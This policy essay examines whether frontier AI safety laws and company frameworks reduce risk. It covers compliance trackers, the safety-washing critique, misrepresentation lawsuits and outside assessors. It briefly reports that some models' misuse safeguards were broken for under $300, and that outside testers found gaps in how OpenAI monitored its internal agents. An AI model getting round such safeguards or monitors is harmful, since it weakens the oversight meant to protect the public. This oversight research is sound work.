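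The Midas Project examined the narrower question of whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul. Its tracker grades their frameworks as written and, where there is evidence, as carried out. In February 2025, most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Ten months later, Stelling and colleagues listed six signatories that still had no published framework. A missing framework is easy to verify, which makes it better evidence than most grades, but it shows only that a company broke its promise, which doesn't establish that its models are dangerous.

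Companies may also be more likely to keep a promise when outsiders can see whether they have kept it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on their commitments to mark AI-made content and worst on those to protect model weights from theft. Secrecy could explain part of this difference, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it.

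### Comparing legal status with test results

Anthropic and Mistral AI scored at opposite ends of the index, yet both signed the whole Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign any of it and scored four times as high as Mistral. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to how the reviewers rated it. But the reviewers' evidence ended two months before the AI Office gained its full powers, so the comparison can't show what the Code achieves when enforced.

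Tests of the models themselves are better evidence. FAR.AI, a research group, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. All four developers had signed the Code's safety and security chapter, and Google DeepMind had the same risk assessment grade in the index as Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither the signature nor the grade predicted which safeguards would hold.

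The Future of Life Institute reports a complaint from the index's own panel about "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. But FAR.AI's July results showed more than marginal differences in resistance to misuse. The complaint may be fairer about loss of control, which FAR.AI did not test. On that subject, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a December tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, which also found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst.

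Neither the index nor SaferAI's study grades companies against the text of a law. The index compares its indicators with the EU Code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but only to give reviewers context. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble provisions of the Code, but leave a proper mapping to later work.

*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a large dataset of compliance cases, shows how such a mapping can go wrong. It marks the documentation for Mistral's Mixtral model as violating SB 53, but Mistral released that model in late 2023, nearly two years before California passed the law. Schwab and colleagues also estimate that the company's models are below the 10^26 threshold. The "rule" that the dataset applies is a passage in which the legislature explains why it wants mandatory reporting, and it imposes no duty.

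A better study would compare models just above a threshold with models just below it, before and after the duties took effect, and measure an outcome such as FAR.AI's cost of attack. If safeguards on models above the EU's 10^25 line improved faster after August 2026 than safeguards on those below it, the law would be a plausible cause. But few models are near the line, and developers can choose which side to be on. Researchers could also run human uplift trials, which compare how well people do at a harmful task (or a harmless stand-in for one) with and without a model. The institute found that no company had run such trials for the flagship models in the index.

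### What companies did before the laws

Companies were publishing safety frameworks well before any law required them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first ones to September 2023, two years before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The passage that *OmniCompliance-100K* wrongly treats as a rule acknowledges that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. All five American companies in the index had a framework by the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026. For these companies, the law can be credited only with changes to the documents or to how faithfully the companies follow them.

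The changes to the documents look modest. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized Meta's framework for leaving it unclear who made decisions, and xAI's for not specifying what would follow if a model crossed a threshold. By the summer edition, Meta had added detail about how it identifies risks and how harm might occur. But its board still had no power over model releases, and xAI still had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision. A company can meet SB 53's requirement to describe its approach to governance without giving anyone a veto.

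Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The new laws may have contributed, because a specific promise is riskier for a company once a state can enforce it. Competition is probably the bigger cause, since several of the revised promises depend on what rivals do.

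In the table, one of the five American companies got a higher grade in the first months of SB 53, two got lower grades and two stayed the same. Of the three Chinese companies with an earlier grade, two got lower grades and one stayed the same. These changes aren't evidence for or against the law, because there are so few companies, and a new reviewer and two new indicators could also have affected the grades.

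Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment, so the law certainly added the threat of a penalty.

### The charge that safety work serves to resist regulation

Some critics doubt that more documentation is progress. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety techniques to steer governments away from binding rules. They borrow a distinction from Wu's 2003 paper on file-sharing networks, between technologies that help a company avoid an existing law and those that help it secure a more favourable one. They put encryption and synthetic data in the first group, and model evaluations, open-source releases and alignment techniques in the second.

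Yew and Judge give the example of evaluations, which companies describe as rigorous enough to support a safety framework, while describing the science behind them as too immature for detailed legislation. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the science's "nascency" as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Companies help pay for the research needed to develop the science, and that research makes their voluntary frameworks look more authoritative. Yew and Judge compare the outside evaluators to credit rating agencies, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

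Google asked the EU in 2021 to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act contains an open-source exemption. Google got something it wanted, but many universities and volunteer programmers wanted it too.

Amodei's two positions are also easier to reconcile than the argument implies. A test that often gives false alarms may still be good enough to make a developer look more closely at a model, but too unreliable to decide whether the developer has broken the law. Yew and Judge argue that a technique can work and still serve a company's interest in weak regulation, so legislators should ask who benefits from the conclusion that it is too early to act. That is sound advice, but an evaluation isn't safety-washing just because the company benefits from it. If the evaluation leads the company to fix a dangerous model, it has reduced the risk, regardless of how the company's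 lobbyists used the results.

Singer and colleagues also consider the science immature, but they defend SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence needed for later rules. They think California also has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a company's safety claims turn out to be incomplete or misleading. This seems too optimistic for risks inside a company. As the paper concedes, a developer could understate the danger of its internal models if no outsider can check what it reports.

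The reply succeeds only if stricter rules follow. Illinois has already added an audit to California's model, which is a good sign. If California were still relying on companies' own frameworks in 2035, with ten years of reports unused, Yew and Judge would have been right about SB 53.

### Legal checks on empty claims

The written record is already useful in court. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that anyone can compare what a company discloses under an AI law with what it tells customers and investors. If the two don't match, the company may face one case under the AI law and another under consumer protection, fraud or securities law.

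Their main example is a crash in October 2023, when a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to tell regulators what really happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key parts of the case proceed. The court used the regulatory record as a benchmark for judging whether the public statements were false and whether the company knew it.

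The court also ruled that calling the cars "Level 4 autonomy" was grounds for a claim, but calling them "fully driverless" was not. An industry standard defines the levels of autonomy, so the court could check the cars against it. Reasonable investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

Frontier AI laws supply many new terms of this kind. "Our models are safe" is probably too vague to sue over, since courts often treat such statements as puffery, or ordinary sales talk. "None of our models poses a catastrophic risk" may be specific enough in California, where a statute defines catastrophic risk and the company has sent the state its own assessments. A company can also overstate what its safety practices cover. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, while its chief executive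 tells investors that the reporting covers every system built on them.

Unintended safety-washing is harder to penalize because the claim is true or at least arguable. A customer who relied on the statement "not a frontier model under California law" could not say it was false and would have to argue that it was misleading in context, for instance because the company printed it under the heading "Why you can trust our model". Consumer protection law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, but the customer would still have to convince a court that the overall impression was wrong.

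Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public, because it is harder to check against a legal definition. This is sensible advice for a client but unfortunate for everyone else, because precise claims carry the legal risk and companies can reduce it by making vague ones.

Securities class actions are also limited because they protect investors, typically after bad news has lowered a share price, and do nothing for people harmed by a model. Cornerstone Research, which Pao and colleagues cite, counted 16 AI-related suits of this kind in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023. The suits may still make executives more careful. Connecticut's new AI law requires large frontier developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports about catastrophic risk. After a disaster, investors could use those summaries to argue that the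 company knew its public reassurances were false.

Enforcement has so far relied mainly on older laws. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into what companies had told users and parents about companion chatbots. It did not accuse anyone of a violation. California went much further in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million. If a company thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of losing a case over one broken promise, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which wouldn't pay for much monitoring. A company that considered only the fines would therefore have little reason to keep an expensive promise. But fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may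 cost more than any fine.

### Assessors inside the companies

An outsider with good access can check a claim before anyone is harmed. In June 2026 such checks were rare. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payments from developers compromised some of the external testing. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

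Access has improved since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* calls this the first such assessment across companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access much like an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

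Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners work for a government that can give the bank orders. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

Early results from outside testing are encouraging. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to give them access. They reported gaps, and OpenAI now monitors more of its training and testing. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement is due to the testers, because the Hugging Face intrusion had given OpenAI a strong reason to act anyway. Even so, this is closer to evidence of lower risk than anything in the ratings, since outsiders looked for a specific weakness and OpenAI strengthened the monitoring they tested.

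Under the White House Accord, six companies are to hire auditors by the end of December. These audits could show whether such access works when the company being checked is less willing.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Gap it would narrow | Main cost | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition based on capability, which an agency updates | Efficient and distilled models below a compute threshold | Repeated testing; developers learn their status late | Whether covered companies do anything useful |
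| Designation by an official | A dangerous model that the general test misses | Less certainty for developers; possible lawsuits | Models that no official notices |
| Third-party audits | Companies that check their own compliance | Fees, staff time and access to secrets | Weak standards |
| Mutual recognition between governments | Duplicate paperwork under different laws | Each government has to trust the other's checks | Dangers that neither government tests for |
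| Rules on what "compliant" may mean in public | True claims that customers misunderstand | Enforcement; possible legal challenges | The danger itself |

A capability-based definition would help most with the models that the current thresholds miss, but it would need constant updating. The institute notes that models have already saturated some benchmarks for dangerous abilities, scoring so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. An agency that based its definition on such a benchmark would soon have to replace it. The regulator proposed in all three federal bills would evaluate advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues, so it could probably keep the definition current at little extra cost. Designation needs fewer tests because officials can concentrate on one suspicious model. It would work best as a supplement for cases like ESM3, provided the law let officials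 designate narrow models.

Audits are the most direct remedy for hollow compliance, but seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit. Auditors also need a better standard than the company's own framework. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences developers already use. A legislature could adopt a standard like this quickly, and no company could plausibly claim it was impossible to meet. It would not push the best developers to improve, but it might have exposed the weaknesses in the safeguards that were broken for under $300.

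Mutual recognition would mainly save money. For example, California and New York set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, and a single report that both states accepted would spare companies some work without hiding any information. But mutual recognition would be dangerous if it covered exemptions as well as assessments. If the EU excused every model that California doesn't cover, xAI would have no systemic-risk duties for Grok-2. Governments should therefore limit mutual recognition to completed safety work.

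Rules on public claims would be the cheapest option. A government could require any company that cites its compliance as evidence of safety to name the model, the dangers it was legally required to test for, and who checked the results. A company with a chatbot just below the EU's threshold would have to write something like "We comply with the AI Act, which did not require us to test whether this model can help build weapons." Many companies would rather drop the claim, and customers would lose little if they did.

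Companies might also challenge such a rule in court. xAI is already fighting a California law that makes developers disclose facts about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. The same reasoning would support a rule on compliance claims, but xAI has appealed.
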